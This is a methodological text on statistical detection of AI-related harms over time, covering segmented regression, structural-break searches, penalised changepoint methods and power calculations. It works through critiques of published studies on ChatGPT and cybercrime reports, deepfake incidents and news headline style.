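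Pairs of methods disagreed about statistical significance at the 5 per cent level in 3 to 21 per cent of series for the change of level, and in 6 to 25 per cent for the change of trend, depending on the pair. Newey-West and adjusted REML disagreed most often. For the change of level, Newey-West gave a significant result where adjusted REML did not in 20 per cent of series, and the reverse happened in 1 per cent.

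Because the methods almost always disagree in the same direction, an analyst who tries several and reports the most favourable result will usually end up with one that understates the uncertainty. Turner and colleagues therefore encourage researchers to name their method before the analysis. They also advise against basing a conclusion on whether a result is statistically significant.

Different statistical methods can give very different p-values for the same series. Turner, Forbes and colleagues reanalysed 34 months of hospital infection rates before and after a change in cleaning. All six methods estimated a drop in level of between 0.37 and 0.44 infections per 1,000 patient-days, but the p-values ranged from 0.002 to 0.095.

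The typical series in the comparison had 41 points and little autocorrelation. The median estimate of autocorrelation was 0.20 with REML and about 0.05 with ARIMA and Prais-Winsten. Weekly cybercrime counts can be far more autocorrelated, so the choice of method probably matters more for them.

### ChatGPT's release and cybercrime reports

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) is the best-known attempt to apply this design to AI and crime. Luu and Samuel fitted segmented regressions to weekly counts from two public reporting sites, testing for a change at ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

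The first site, AbuseIPDB, collects reports of internet addresses that have sent spam, attacked servers or done other harm. It publishes only the latest 30 days, so Luu and Samuel used the Internet Archive's saved copies to piece together a longer record, which covers January 2022 to October 2023 and contains 464,190,074 reported addresses. The second, Chainabuse, collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. The record from that site runs from January 2021 to 10 October 2023 and contains 281,115 reports.

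Their main results come from ordinary regression. As a robustness check, they refitted both models as ARIMA regressions and added the Bitcoin price to the Chainabuse model because higher prices might attract more criminals.

| Weekly coefficient | AbuseIPDB, ordinary | AbuseIPDB, ARIMA | Chainabuse, ordinary | Chainabuse, ARIMA with Bitcoin price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 3,931,000 | 3,931,000 | 529 | 870 |
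| Old trend | 14,110 (p = 0.057) | 14,110 (p = 0.357) | 4.2 (p = 0.005) | 2.3 (p = 0.674) |
| Change of level | 1,120,000 (p < 0.001) | 1,120,000 (p < 0.001) | 722 (p < 0.001) | 700 (p = 0.033) |
| Change of trend | −16,670 (p = 0.079) | −16,670 (p = 0.404) | 10.2 (p = 0.044) | 13.6 (p = 0.263) |

By the release date, the old AbuseIPDB trend had reached about 4.6 million reports a week, so the step is a rise of roughly 24 per cent. The old Chainabuse trend had reached about 950, so its step is a rise of 76 per cent. Luu and Samuel read these steps as support for their hypothesis that the release of generative AI is associated with more malicious activity online.

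The steps remain after correcting for autocorrelation. The correction was necessary because the ARIMA estimates of carry-over from one week to the next are 0.60 and 0.65. Luu and Samuel had tested both series for stationarity, but that test checks whether shocks eventually fade and gives little information about whether neighbouring weeks are alike. The corrected interval for the Chainabuse step is very wide, from 58 to 1,342 reports a week.

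The findings about trend are no longer significant after the correction. Luu and Samuel describe a sustained long-term increase in crypto scams, but the change in trend could easily be zero. They also write that their findings stay significant after controlling for Bitcoin prices, but this is true only of the step.

For AbuseIPDB, the decline after the initial jump may not be real, given its p-value. If it is real, it is not trivial beside the jump, although the paper calls it that. A loss of 16,670 a week for 47 weeks adds up to about 780,000, or 70 per cent of the jump, and the excess would vanish after 67 weeks.

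The published AbuseIPDB coefficients are the same to every printed digit in the ARIMA and ordinary regression models, which normally give somewhat different estimates. The ARIMA software may have stopped at its starting values, which would make its standard errors doubtful, so the figures are worth checking before reuse.

The Chainabuse totals are also odd. In an ordinary regression of this kind, the fitted values always add up to the total of the data. For AbuseIPDB they match to within 3 per cent, but over Chainabuse's roughly 145 weeks they add up to about 163,000 reports, not 281,115. Either about two-fifths of the reports never entered the weekly series or something is wrong with the coefficients.

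### Did ChatGPT cause the steps?

Even a perfectly estimated step can be attributed to ChatGPT only under further assumptions, which Waken, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis*. The date must be known exactly, nobody can have reacted in advance, and the make-up of the group under study must not change in a way that affects the outcome. The counterfactual must have the right shape, and no other shock can hit the series at or after the date. The cybercrime study has problems with most of these assumptions.

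A step at the release date implies that criminals raised their output by about a quarter almost at once. OpenAI counted about a million ChatGPT users after five days, so the estimated step amounts to roughly one extra malicious-address report a week for every user. Attacks on servers are mostly automated, but OpenAI didn't let other software call the model behind ChatGPT until March 2023. *Back to the Hype*, by security researchers at the vendor TrendAI, found that criminals adopt AI more slowly than legitimate businesses do. A gradual rise through 2023 would fit all this better than a step in the first week of December 2022.

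The later trend also fits awkwardly with an AI explanation, because the estimated excess on AbuseIPDB shrank while AI use grew throughout 2023. Luu and Samuel suggest that people became more wary of AI-driven scams and that defences improved. That's possible, but a one-off change in who reports to the site would produce the same pattern. ChatGPT's release also doesn't clearly mark the start of commercial generative AI. Luu and Samuel call ChatGPT the first commercialised generative AI model, but GitHub was already selling Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, in mid-2022.

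The count on AbuseIPDB depends on how many system administrators report to it. Companies can connect their security software to the site, so one large newcomer could add a great many reports overnight, much as single firms have moved the CyberTipline totals. Luu and Samuel note that the weekly count varied much more after the release. A few big automated reporters would produce that, but so would a change in the attacks. The model doesn't adjust for the number of distinct reporters each week, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

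Chainabuse's history is better documented, and it is a serious problem for the study. According to The Block's *TRM Labs unveils community-driven scam reporting platform* (2022), the site opened to the public on 18 May 2022, but the study's series starts 72 weeks earlier. On opening day the site covered seven blockchains, and the one with the most reports had 249, which suggests fewer than 2,000 reports in all. The study's fitted line implies about 49,000 reports over the 72 weeks before the site opened, so most of them must have entered the database later from another source.

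The most likely source is an older site, BitcoinAbuse. *Clean Up the Mess* (2024), a study of the quality of crypto abuse reports, gathered 287,823 reports from it and estimated that these were 86 per cent of the total. BitcoinAbuse began sending its users to Chainabuse in early June 2023, about halfway through the study's "after" period. On 11 October 2023, the day after the study's data end, TRM Labs, which runs Chainabuse, announced that it had acquired BitcoinAbuse and combined all the earlier reports into one platform (TRM Labs, 2023).

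The series therefore probably joins two sites, one of which opened during the baseline. Suppose weekly reports were flat until Chainabuse opened, then rose steadily as people discovered the site, and ChatGPT had no effect. By a rough calculation, growth of about 23 reports a week from opening day would reproduce the old trend of 4.2 that Luu and Samuel estimated, because the line is fitted to 72 flat weeks and 28 rising ones. That line would be too low at the end of November 2022, so the regression would show a step of about 340 and an upward change of trend of about 19. The published figures are 722 and 10. The opening of the site could therefore account for nearly half of the step and all of the change of trend, but the rest of the step would need another explanation. The June 2023 redirection wouldn't explain it, because a jump that late makes the "after" line steeper and lowers its starting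 point.

**The collapse of FTX.** FTX, then one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Its failure left a huge number of customers out of pocket, who may well have filed complaints and been targeted by swindlers offering to recover their money. The Bitcoin price is a poor proxy for these effects because it reflects the state of the market, not the number of people who feel cheated.

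Weekly data can't separate the collapse of FTX from the release of ChatGPT about three weeks later. If the whole jump in crypto reports had happened three weeks before the release, a regression with its date fixed at the release would still estimate a step about 88 per cent as large as the jump. If the jump had happened three weeks after the release, just before Christmas, the estimate would be about 75 per cent. However, the collapse of FTX doesn't explain the AbuseIPDB result, because a failed exchange has no obvious link to attacks on servers.

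Luu and Samuel mention that a control series would strengthen the analysis, but they don't use one. They offer the second site as added support, and it helps somewhat that both series rose. But different outside influences could affect the two sites, so each rise could have its own cause.

They also tested only the release date. Fitting steps at pretend dates in the spring and summer of 2022 to the AbuseIPDB baseline alone would show how often a series with this much carry-over produces a large step without any real change. For Chainabuse, the model should include a break at the May 2022 opening regardless of what happened in November, and the step at ChatGPT's release should be judged by what remains of it after that break is included. Trying every possible date is a different kind of test, with stricter thresholds.

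Luu and Samuel concede some of this. They write that readers should interpret causality with caution, since observational data often miss other factors that affect the outcome, and they recommend interviewing security specialists to learn how criminals really use AI. In discussing their results, however, they go further and treat the jump as a display of new "action possibilities" that AI gave to criminals. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that reports on both sites ran well above a straight-line projection after November 2022, and for the crypto site the projection itself is unsound.

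### A stronger use of the same date

The release of ChatGPT can work as a break date for outcomes that its users can change on the day they start using it. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) applied segmented regression to weekly activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, for a year on either side of the release. A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT doesn't need to post the question, so an immediate drop in activity is plausible.

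They also looked for evidence of the mechanism by having one of OpenAI's models answer 54,575 of the site's questions and measuring how closely users' answers resembled the model's. After the release, the resemblance grew among people who had previously mostly asked questions. The equivalent for cybercrime would be to sample scam messages from each week and score them for signs of AI writing.

Kim and colleagues fitted separate lines for different groups of users. After ChatGPT's release, those who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, while those who had mostly answered questions answered fewer. The researchers sorted users by what they did in the year before the release, so that at least 80 per cent of a "consumer's" posts were questions. People chosen for an extreme year tend to be less extreme in the next one, with or without ChatGPT, and here the sorting year ends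 on the date being tested, so some of the apparent step may come from the sorting alone. Sorting users on an earlier year and starting the series after it would remove this problem, but varying the 80 per cent threshold, as the researchers did, does not.

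## Searching for a change when the date is unknown

A model's release date is only a guess about when AI began to affect a series, so an analyst may prefer to test many dates and see where the trend changes most sharply. But this search will find a best candidate even in a series where nothing happened, so it requires stronger evidence than a test of one date chosen in advance.

### From one date to every date

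The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow introduced in 1960, checks for a structural break at one date fixed in advance. The analyst fits a single line to the whole series and adds up the squared distances between the points and the line. The analyst then fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up the squared distances again. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

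F = [(S1 − S2) / k] / [S2 / (n − 2k)]

S1 is the total for one line, S2 is the total for two lines, n is the number of points, and k is the number of coefficients in each line (two, for a level and a slope).

For the invented fraud agency's eight quarterly averages, fitting one line leaves a sum of squared residuals of 12,707. Fitting two lines, with a break at the start of quarter 5, reduces it to 3,600. The Chow test's F statistic is therefore (9,107 / 2) / (3,600 / 4), or 5.06. With so few points, the 5 per cent critical value is 6.94, so the break is not significant at that level (p = 0.08). Segmented regression found a significant step in the same data, but it tested only the change in level. The Chow test covers level and slope together, and the evidence for a new slope was weak.

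Now suppose the agency has no date in mind. If each line needs at least three quarters, there are three possible dates.

| New line starts in | Squared distances left over | F |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter 4 | 6,877 | 1.70 |
| Quarter 5 | 3,600 | 5.06 |
| Quarter 6 | 11,877 | 0.14 |

The search correctly picks quarter 5. The largest F over all the candidate dates is called the *sup-F* statistic (short for supremum). Because it is the maximum of many F values, it exceeds the ordinary critical value far too often. In a long series with independent errors and no change, the sup-F from a search for a shift in level over the middle 70 per cent of dates will exceed the ordinary 5 per cent critical value about 40 per cent of the time.

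The ordinary tables of critical values fail here because the break date exists only if there was a break. Andrews published critical values for this situation in 1993 and corrected them in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003). For models with eight changing coefficients, the 1993 values were too small, so a nominal 5 per cent test had a real false-positive rate of 8.4 per cent. The values below are for long series and a search that leaves out the first and last 15 per cent of dates.

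| Coefficients that may change | Ordinary F, 5% | Sup-F, 5% | Ordinary F, 1% | Sup-F, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 | 6.63 | 12.16 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 5.86 | 4.61 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 6.02 |

*Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives an example with seven coefficients and a statistic of 27 (on a scale that multiplies F by the number of coefficients). The sup-F p-value, which accounts for the search over dates, is 0.008, while the ordinary table would give about 0.0003.

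The search leaves out both ends of the series because a line fitted to a handful of points can take almost any slope. In five years of monthly data, this excludes break dates in the latest nine months, which are often the months an official is asking about. Hansen also notes that Andrews's theory assumes explanatory variables whose behaviour stays the same over time. A time trend breaks that assumption, so the table is only a rough guide for a model with a slope. It is safer to simulate a few thousand series with the same trend, noise and carry-over but no break, run the same search on each, and see how often the largest F exceeds the real one.

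An analyst who has some idea of the date can also search a shorter window, such as 2023 alone. The critical value falls because testing fewer dates makes a large test statistic less likely to arise by chance, but the analyst has to choose the window before looking at the counts.

### Several breaks, and how well they can be dated

A long series may have broken more than once, as the FBI's complaint total probably has. The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method finds the set of dates that leaves the smallest total of squared distances. It avoids trying every combination by building the best division of the whole series from the best divisions of its parts. To choose the number of breaks, the analyst starts with none and adds one at a time, stopping when the next break fails a sup-F-type test. Each segment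 has a minimum length, often 15 per cent of the series.

The method gives a confidence interval for each date, and these intervals are often wide. For a simple shift in level, a 95 per cent interval extends either side of the estimated date by roughly

11 × (scatter / size of shift)²

months. With the agency's scatter of 100 reports and a step of 180, that is 3.4 months, or about four after rounding up. If half of each month's deviation carries over into the next, the effective noise variance triples and the interval grows to about eleven months either side. Centred on the spring of 2023, it would take in the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

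Collecting more data doesn't help much to date the change, because only the months close to the break carry information about when it happened. Ten more years of counts would establish that the level had changed but leave the date about as uncertain as before.

### Penalties and probabilities

Computer scientists and statisticians often use a different approach called penalised segmentation. The best-known version is PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which divides a series into segments so as to make this total as small as possible:

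squared distances from each segment's own average + penalty × number of breaks

Each added break improves the fit but also adds a penalty, so the algorithm keeps a break only if the improvement is larger than the penalty. PELT is guaranteed to find the best possible division. It is fast because it discards, as it goes, any date that can no longer be the most recent break in the best solution.

Suppose the agency has twelve months averaging 1,000 reports and twelve averaging 1,180. Adding a break between them reduces the total squared distance by 12 × 12 / 24 × 180², or 194,400, which is about 19 times the noise variance of 10,000. A common default penalty is twice the logarithm of the number of points, in units of the noise variance. Here that is 6.4, so PELT reports a break. With a penalty of 25, it would report none. The penalty acts as a critical value but usually comes without a stated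 false-alarm rate, and an analyst who adjusts it until the breaks look sensible cannot state one.

Bayesian changepoint methods give a probability for each possible date of a break. The analyst states beforehand how likely a break is at each date, and the method updates those probabilities with the data. If the agency's eight quarters contain exactly one break, and the three dates in the table were equally likely beforehand, the updated probabilities are 70 per cent for quarter 5, 22 per cent for quarter 4 and 7 per cent for quarter 6. This is more useful than answering "quarter 5", because anyone who wants to blame a model released that quarter can see that the odds of the break having happened then are a little better than two to one, even before considering whether the model caused it.

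The weakness of these figures is that they are calculated on the assumption that a break occurred. To calculate the probability that no break occurred, the analyst must also specify how common breaks are and how large they tend to be, and nobody has much basis for either number for AI-driven harm.

### Breaks that are not there

PELT in its usual form assumes that each segment is flat. The agency's fraud count was rising by 10 reports a month long before AI models had any effect on it. Over five years with the usual scatter of 100, PELT with the default penalty would split that steady rise into three or four flat steps, producing two or three false breaks. Fitting a sloping line to each segment fixes this, but PELT will then split a smoothly accelerating series into several straight pieces, again producing false breaks.

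In a *random walk*, each month's value equals the previous month's plus a random shock. The shocks never fade, so the series drifts to new levels and will look as if its trend has broken, often several times. The opposite mistake also happens. Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that the standard tests for a random walk (unit-root tests) tend to mistake a steady trend with one break for a random walk. When he allowed for breaks at the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973, most of the American economic series he studied looked like steady trends apart from those breaks. Critics replied that he had picked those dates because output visibly changed then, so his critical values should have accounted for a search over possible dates. The same objection applies to anyone who picks November 2022 as the break date after seeing a rise in 2023.

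Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends as one of three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years. But these tests need long series, and few AI-related series are long.

Milder carry-over also causes false detections. In the weekly cybercrime counts from the study of ChatGPT's release, an estimated 60% of each week's deviation carried over into the next. This makes an uncorrected F statistic for a shift in level about four times too large, so a search would find breaks in most series where nothing had changed, even with the proper sup-F critical value.

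### Slow onsets and wrong dates

AI's effects probably build gradually, so a method that looks for a sudden step will place it partway through the change. Suppose a series is flat for two years and then climbs steadily for two. Even with no noise, the best-fitting single step falls nine months after the climb began, so an analyst who took the step as the start of the change would look for causes too late.

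An existing trend can instead make the estimated date too early. Suppose the agency's monthly count rises by 10 each month for four years, and AI adds 90 reports a month from month 37. A search for a single shift in level puts it at month 31, six months before AI had any effect. Such a search splits a steadily rising series near its middle, and the step AI adds is too small to move the split all the way to month 37. AI's defenders could then wrongly argue that the change came before AI had any effect.

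The usual confidence interval for the date of a change assumes that the model has the right shape, so it doesn't cover errors from choosing the wrong one. The natural check is to fit a model with a bend instead of a step. If the two estimated dates differ by many months, a range is more accurate than a single date.

### The deepfake break of March 2022

The best test of these methods on AI harm so far is the deepfake analysis by Abraham and colleagues. It covers 296 incidents, drawn from 1,114 press reports, over the 103 months from March 2017 to September 2025.

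The researchers fitted a model that predicts each month's incidents from Google searches for "deepfake", the availability of deepfake tools and a curved time trend. They then ran PELT on the differences between the logarithms of the actual and predicted counts. The main break was in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged.

The number of breaks depended on the penalty. They tried 20 values, evenly spaced from 0.5 to 10.

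| Penalty | Segments found |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1.0 to 2.5 | 5 |
| 3.0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 8.0 to 10.0 | 2 |

They chose three segments because half of the penalty values they tried gave that result. But the values were evenly spaced, which favours three segments. In proportional terms, the range that gives five segments (1.0 to 2.5) is as wide as the range that gives three (3.0 to 7.5). Their chosen penalty of 3.0 is also the lowest value tried that gives three segments.

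The five-segment fit has no break in March 2022. The unexplained part of the series rises slowly from October 2021, when there were about 0.7 incidents a month, then jumps in January 2023, when the rate reaches 6.7. A method limited to one break in that stretch puts it between the two changes, in March 2022, five months after the slow rise began and ten months before the jump. Only about ten incidents fall in the 15 months from October 2021 to December 2022, so a few press stories determine the date.

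The model may also have created part of the break. Between July 2020 and February 2022 the unexplained signal was well below its average, and the appendix labels most of this period "COVID-era suppression". But the number of incidents had gone up slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3 a month. The signal fell because the model's prediction was rising faster than the counts, so the recovery in March 2022 is partly the end of a dip that the fitted curve created. The researchers also made breaks easier to find by choosing an overdispersion setting that fits the counts worse than the best available one. They argued that the better fit leaves residuals too smooth for PELT to work on.

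The paper's own robustness check moves the date. The tool-availability index counts the stars that users give to software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and old stars lose half their weight every 24 months. The main analysis puts the break in March 2022. The check puts it in February 2022 with a half-life of 6 or 12 months, and in September 2021 with 24 months, even though that last run uses the same half-life and penalty as the main analysis. The paper counts all three results as confirming its finding, which is fair for the broad claim that deepfake incidents rose to a lastingly higher level, as the raw counts already show. But the evidence narrows the date only to between about September 2021 and January 2023, a range that includes ChatGPT's release.

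### Naming the cause after finding the date

Roop and FaceFusion, two free programs that swap faces in video, came out 14 and 17 months after the March 2022 break, although Abraham and colleagues write that the break coincides with their mainstream release. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes GitHub's records of open-source projects, dates Roop's code repository to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023. Changelog Nightly's *roop, YouTube-Bot, SkinSFortnite-AltiumWare, TikTok-Bot, Insta-Bot and more!* (2023) listed Roop on 29 May among the most-starred projects it had not featured before.

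The older tools in the index don't fit either, because they had already been available for more than three years. FaceSwap dates from December 2017, according to Star History's *deepfakes/faceswap* (2026), and DeepFaceLab from June 2018, according to Star History's *iperov/DeepFaceLab* (2026).

Even with correct dates, the explanation would not hold, because Roop and FaceFusion are both in the availability index, which the model had already adjusted for. If that adjustment worked, it removed the tools' effect from the signal before PELT searched for changes, so something else caused the remaining break.

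This mistake is easy to make because almost any date is close to a notable event. The same paper lists 22 governance events relevant to deepfakes, from state laws to platform rules. If 22 events were scattered at random over 103 months, a randomly chosen date would have about a two-in-three chance of falling within two months of one. If the list also included model releases, famous fakes and elections, a match would be nearly certain.

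*LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that automates this step. It runs ten detection methods on a series, including PELT, a Bayesian method and Bai and Perron's, then groups breaks that fall close together and keeps those that enough methods (five, for example) agree on. It sends the date, size and direction of each change to a language model, which writes an account of the likely historical cause. Requiring agreement gives some protection against the quirks of any one method, but all ten analyze the same noisy data, so their results are not independent. The language model's account is useful for suggesting causes to investigate, but it is poor evidence because the prompt already assumes that a cause exists near that date.

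Before looking at the counts, an analyst should therefore include the suspected AI causes in the list of dated events, each with a date from a primary record and the expected shape and delay of its effect. A break that matches one of these predictions is then some evidence for that cause. After the search, the analyst should at least look up when the supposed cause happened, which takes a minute for Roop.

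### Testing many series at once

An analyst can also search many series for a change without predicting which ones will show it. In *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, Brogly and McElroy (2025) examined 451 million headlines and links from 26,212 news websites between September 2016 and June 2023. They measured 175 language features, such as how often pronouns or superlatives appear, and averaged each one by day. For each feature they ran one interrupted time series regression at ChatGPT's release and another at Microsoft Copilot's, 350 in all, and looked for a change of trend with a p-value below 0.05.

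If no feature had changed and every test worked as designed, 17 or 18 of the 350 regressions (5 per cent) would still have come out significant. The study reports 13 features as changed, and that number by itself is no evidence that AI altered headlines.

Brogly and McElroy sensibly also tested the dates of earlier models that can hardly have influenced journalists, among them GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind system that they believe the public could never use online. They discarded 91 features that had also changed after those dates, which left the 13. So at least 52 per cent of the 175 features changed at a date when AI can hardly have been the cause. If the tests were sound, chance alone would produce a change at one or more of the four control dates in at most about 19 per cent of features. Either headline style was drifting for other reasons, or the p-values were far too small.

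Both are likely. Brogly and McElroy did not correct the regressions for autocorrelation, citing limits of time and memory. Each regression uses only 708 daily averages, so the correction should have taken little of either. They acknowledge that the frequent changes at the control dates point to a need for better statistics, and conclude only that AI may have had a limited effect on headlines.

The usual remedy for multiple tests is to make each test stricter. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so here a result needs a p-value below 0.05 / 350, or 0.00014. This keeps the chance of even one false positive under 5 per cent but misses many real changes. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.00014, the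 second with twice that, the third with three times that and so on, and counts every result up to the last one that passes as a finding.

At most seven of the 13 features in the published results could pass the Bonferroni threshold, because only seven have a p-value for the new trend printed as "<0.001". Six of those seven are marked "Yes" in the column for the control models, which seems to mean that they also changed at one of the control dates. The remaining feature is the frequency of clauses used as the subject of a sentence, which changed after Copilot's release but not after ChatGPT's.

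These corrections work only if the analyst counts every test, including unpublished ones. Each extra penalty, half-life or date window is another chance to find a break by luck. When the data allow it, a simpler safeguard is to split them before starting. The fraud agency could search half of its regions for a break, then run an ordinary Chow test at that date on the other half. The second test needs no special critical value because the date came from different regions. The result can still be misleading if something else affected all the regions in the same month, such as a new reporting form.

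## How large a change must be and how long detection takes

When a test finds no change in an incident series, either nothing changed or the analyst had too few months of data to detect a change. Before running the test, the analyst can calculate how large a rise it could detect and how long detection would take.

### The waiting time for a step

Suppose an agency knows that it receives an average of 20 reports of some harm per month. Monthly counts are independent, and AI raises the average immediately and permanently. After a number of months fixed in advance, the agency adds up its reports and compares the total with what it would expect at the old average.

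If nothing has changed, the total scatters around months × old mean, with a standard deviation of √(months × D × old mean). D is the dispersion factor, which is 1 for pure chance. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level declares a rise when the total is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the old expectation. If the mean has risen, the total scatters around months × new mean instead, and it clears the line 80 per cent of the time if the line sits 0.84 of the new standard deviations below the new expectation. Combining the two conditions and solving for the number of months gives:

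months needed = D × (1.645 × √old mean + 0.84 × √new mean)² / (new mean − old mean)²

For a rise from 20 to 25, the bracket is 1.645 × 4.47 + 0.84 × 5, or 11.56. Its square is 133.6, and dividing by 5² gives 5.3, so the agency needs six full months of data.

| Rise from 20 reports a month | Months needed, pure chance | Months needed, variance three times the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (to 30) | 1.4 | 4.3 |
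| 25% (to 25) | 5.3 | 16.0 |
| 10% (to 22) | 31.9 | 95.7 |
| 5% (to 21) | 125.6 | 376.7 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as long. An agency that receives 20 reports a month can detect a 50 per cent rise within three months, but it needs more than two and a half years for a 10 per cent rise and ten years for a 5 per cent rise.

Stricter standards lengthen these waits. *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (2016) uses a two-sided test with 90 per cent power. This requires a step of about 3.3 standard errors instead of the 2.5 used here, which makes the wait about three quarters longer. The formula covers only a single test, so an agency that checks its total every month has more chances of a false alarm and has to raise its alarm threshold.

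### Why large counts help less than expected

If report counts varied only by chance, ten times as many reports would cut detection time to a tenth. An agency with 2,000 reports a month would need about ten days to detect a 10 per cent rise, and a national body with 100,000 would detect almost any change at once.

Real counts don't behave like this, because publicity, staffing and criminal fashions can move a large count by much the same percentage as a small one. If the monthly noise is a fixed percentage of the mean, the formula becomes:

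months needed = (2.485 × noise / rise)²

Detecting a rise takes about (2.485 × noise / rise)² months, where noise and rise are percentages of the old mean and 2.485 is 1.645 + 0.84. With noise of 10 per cent, a rise of 5 per cent takes (2.485 × 10 / 5)², or about 25 months, whether the agency receives a thousand reports a month or a million.

A series of 100 reports a month has 10 per cent chance scatter on top of the 10 per cent shared noise, so detecting the same 5 per cent rise takes about 50 months, twice as long as with the shared noise alone. Growing to 1,000 reports a month cuts the wait to 27 months, but growing from there to a million saves only another two or three. This is hard to see from the dispersion factor, which rises with the number of reports even when the percentage noise stays the same. Noise of 10 per cent gives a factor of about 10 at 1,000 reports and about 1,000 at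 100,000. An analyst should therefore measure the noise of the actual series, as a percentage, before assuming that more reports will shorten the wait.

Squires, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Design, implementation, and evaluation of a knowledge translation intervention*, planned a programme to raise the number of organ donors in Canada and calculated in advance how large a change in trend they could detect. They would have 15 years of half-yearly figures, 24 from before the programme and six from after it. At 80 per cent power and with moderate autocorrelation, the smallest detectable change was 5.6 per cent a year in Quebec, 7.8 per cent in Ontario, 8.5 per cent in the western provinces and 14.0 per cent in the Atlantic provinces.

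Ontario had more donors than Quebec, about 220 a year against 140, but its figures were noisier, so a change there had to be larger to be detected. These changes are per year and accumulate, so by the end of the third year the programme would have had to raise donations by about 17 per cent in Quebec and 42 per cent in the Atlantic provinces.

### Autocorrelation and an estimated baseline

The calculations so far assume that the agency knows its old mean exactly and that the months are independent. Usually neither is true, and the invented fraud agency shows how much each assumption affects detection time. It wants to detect a step of 180 reports a month against a scatter of 100. With a known counterfactual and independent months, it needs (2.485 × 100 / 180)², or about two months.

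Autocorrelation multiplies the variance of an average over many months by (1 + r) / (1 − r), where r is the share of each month's deviation that carries over into the next. The factor is 1.5 when r is 0.2, 3 when it is 0.5 and 9 when it is 0.8. The increase is smaller over a short wait, because each month is correlated with fewer others in the average. For the fraud agency, an r of 0.5 lengthens the wait from two months to four.

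The agency also has to estimate its baseline from past data. If it assumes a flat level before and after the onset, the error in the old average adds to the error in the new one, which sets a minimum size of change that the agency can ever detect. The 5 per cent rise with 10 per cent noise takes 25 months to detect if the old mean is known. It takes 42 months with a 60-month baseline and 79 months with a 36-month baseline. With a 24-month baseline, the agency can never detect the rise at this standard because the old average is too uncertain.

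If the series has a trend, the agency must fit a sloping line to the months on each side of the change and estimate the step as the gap between the two lines at that date. A fitted line is least certain at its ends, where its standard error is about twice that of a plain average of the same months. The agency therefore needs about four times as many months to estimate the step with the same precision.

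| What the agency must estimate | Independent months | Carry-over of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the counterfactual is known | 2 | 4 |
| A flat level on each side | 4 | 9 |
| A trend on each side | 16 | 39 |

The figures are months after the onset, and the last two rows assume the same number of months before it. The step is a 16 per cent rise in every row, but the time needed to detect it grows from two months to more than three years. *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* shows a similar increase in its worked example. Reaching 90 per cent power takes 23 further points when the carry-over is 0.5, the step is 1.5 standard deviations and the flat level is estimated from 24 earlier points. Five further points would be enough if the level were known and the points were independent.

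A short baseline also adds more error the further the analyst projects the trend. The next table gives the standard error of the agency's projected trend line, in reports per month, assuming the months are independent.

| Length of baseline | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 62 | 149 | 248 |
| 36 months | 34 | 50 | 69 |
| 60 months | 26 | 34 | 42 |

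With only a year of baseline data, the estimate of how many reports the twelfth month would have had if the trend had not changed is uncertain by about 290 either way. That is more than the excess of 180, and waiting longer makes the comparison worse.

Analysts tend to underestimate autocorrelation when planning, because it is hard to estimate from short series. *Practice facilitation to implement stepped care for unhealthy alcohol use* (Chander, Batey and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned evaluation in three HIV clinics. Chander and colleagues estimated the autocorrelation between months from two years of data and got values from −0.13 to 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.24. A true autocorrelation of 0.5, which would triple the variance, is only about two standard errors from zero. They nevertheless used the low estimates to conclude that they could detect a change in trend of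 0.25 to 0.5 standard deviations.

Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, suggests planning with a higher value than expected, such as 0.6 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. That seems sensible for AI-related series, many of which have only a few years of consistent data.

### Waiting for a ramp

We can use the earlier agency, whose baseline of 20 reports a month is known exactly, to see how long a ramp takes to detect. If AI adds 2 per cent of that baseline in the first month, 4 per cent in the second and so on, the excess is 0.4 reports in the first month and 0.8 in the second, and it totals 0.2 × n × (n + 1) after n months.

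Over 14 months the agency would expect 280 reports without AI, and it gets 42 more. The test detects a change only when the excess reaches about 43, so detection takes about 14 months. By then the monthly count is 28 per cent above its old level. If the variance of the monthly counts is three times their mean, detection takes about 21 months, by which time the count is 42 per cent above its old level.

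Overdispersion triples the time needed to detect a step but lengthens it by only half for a ramp, because the ramp keeps growing while the agency waits. Slower ramps still take a long time to detect, about 23 months for one that adds 1 per cent a month.

Weighting later months more heavily than earlier ones, which suits a ramp, shortens the original 14 months by about one. Having to estimate the earlier trend adds much more time. If the agency fits a line to the data on each side of the onset and tests for a change of slope, it needs about 27 months after the onset and the same number before it, even if the months are independent and the counts are not overdispersed.

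### What simulations add

These formulas rely on simplifications, so methodologists also estimate power by simulation. They generate artificial series that contain a known change and calculate the share in which a test detects it.

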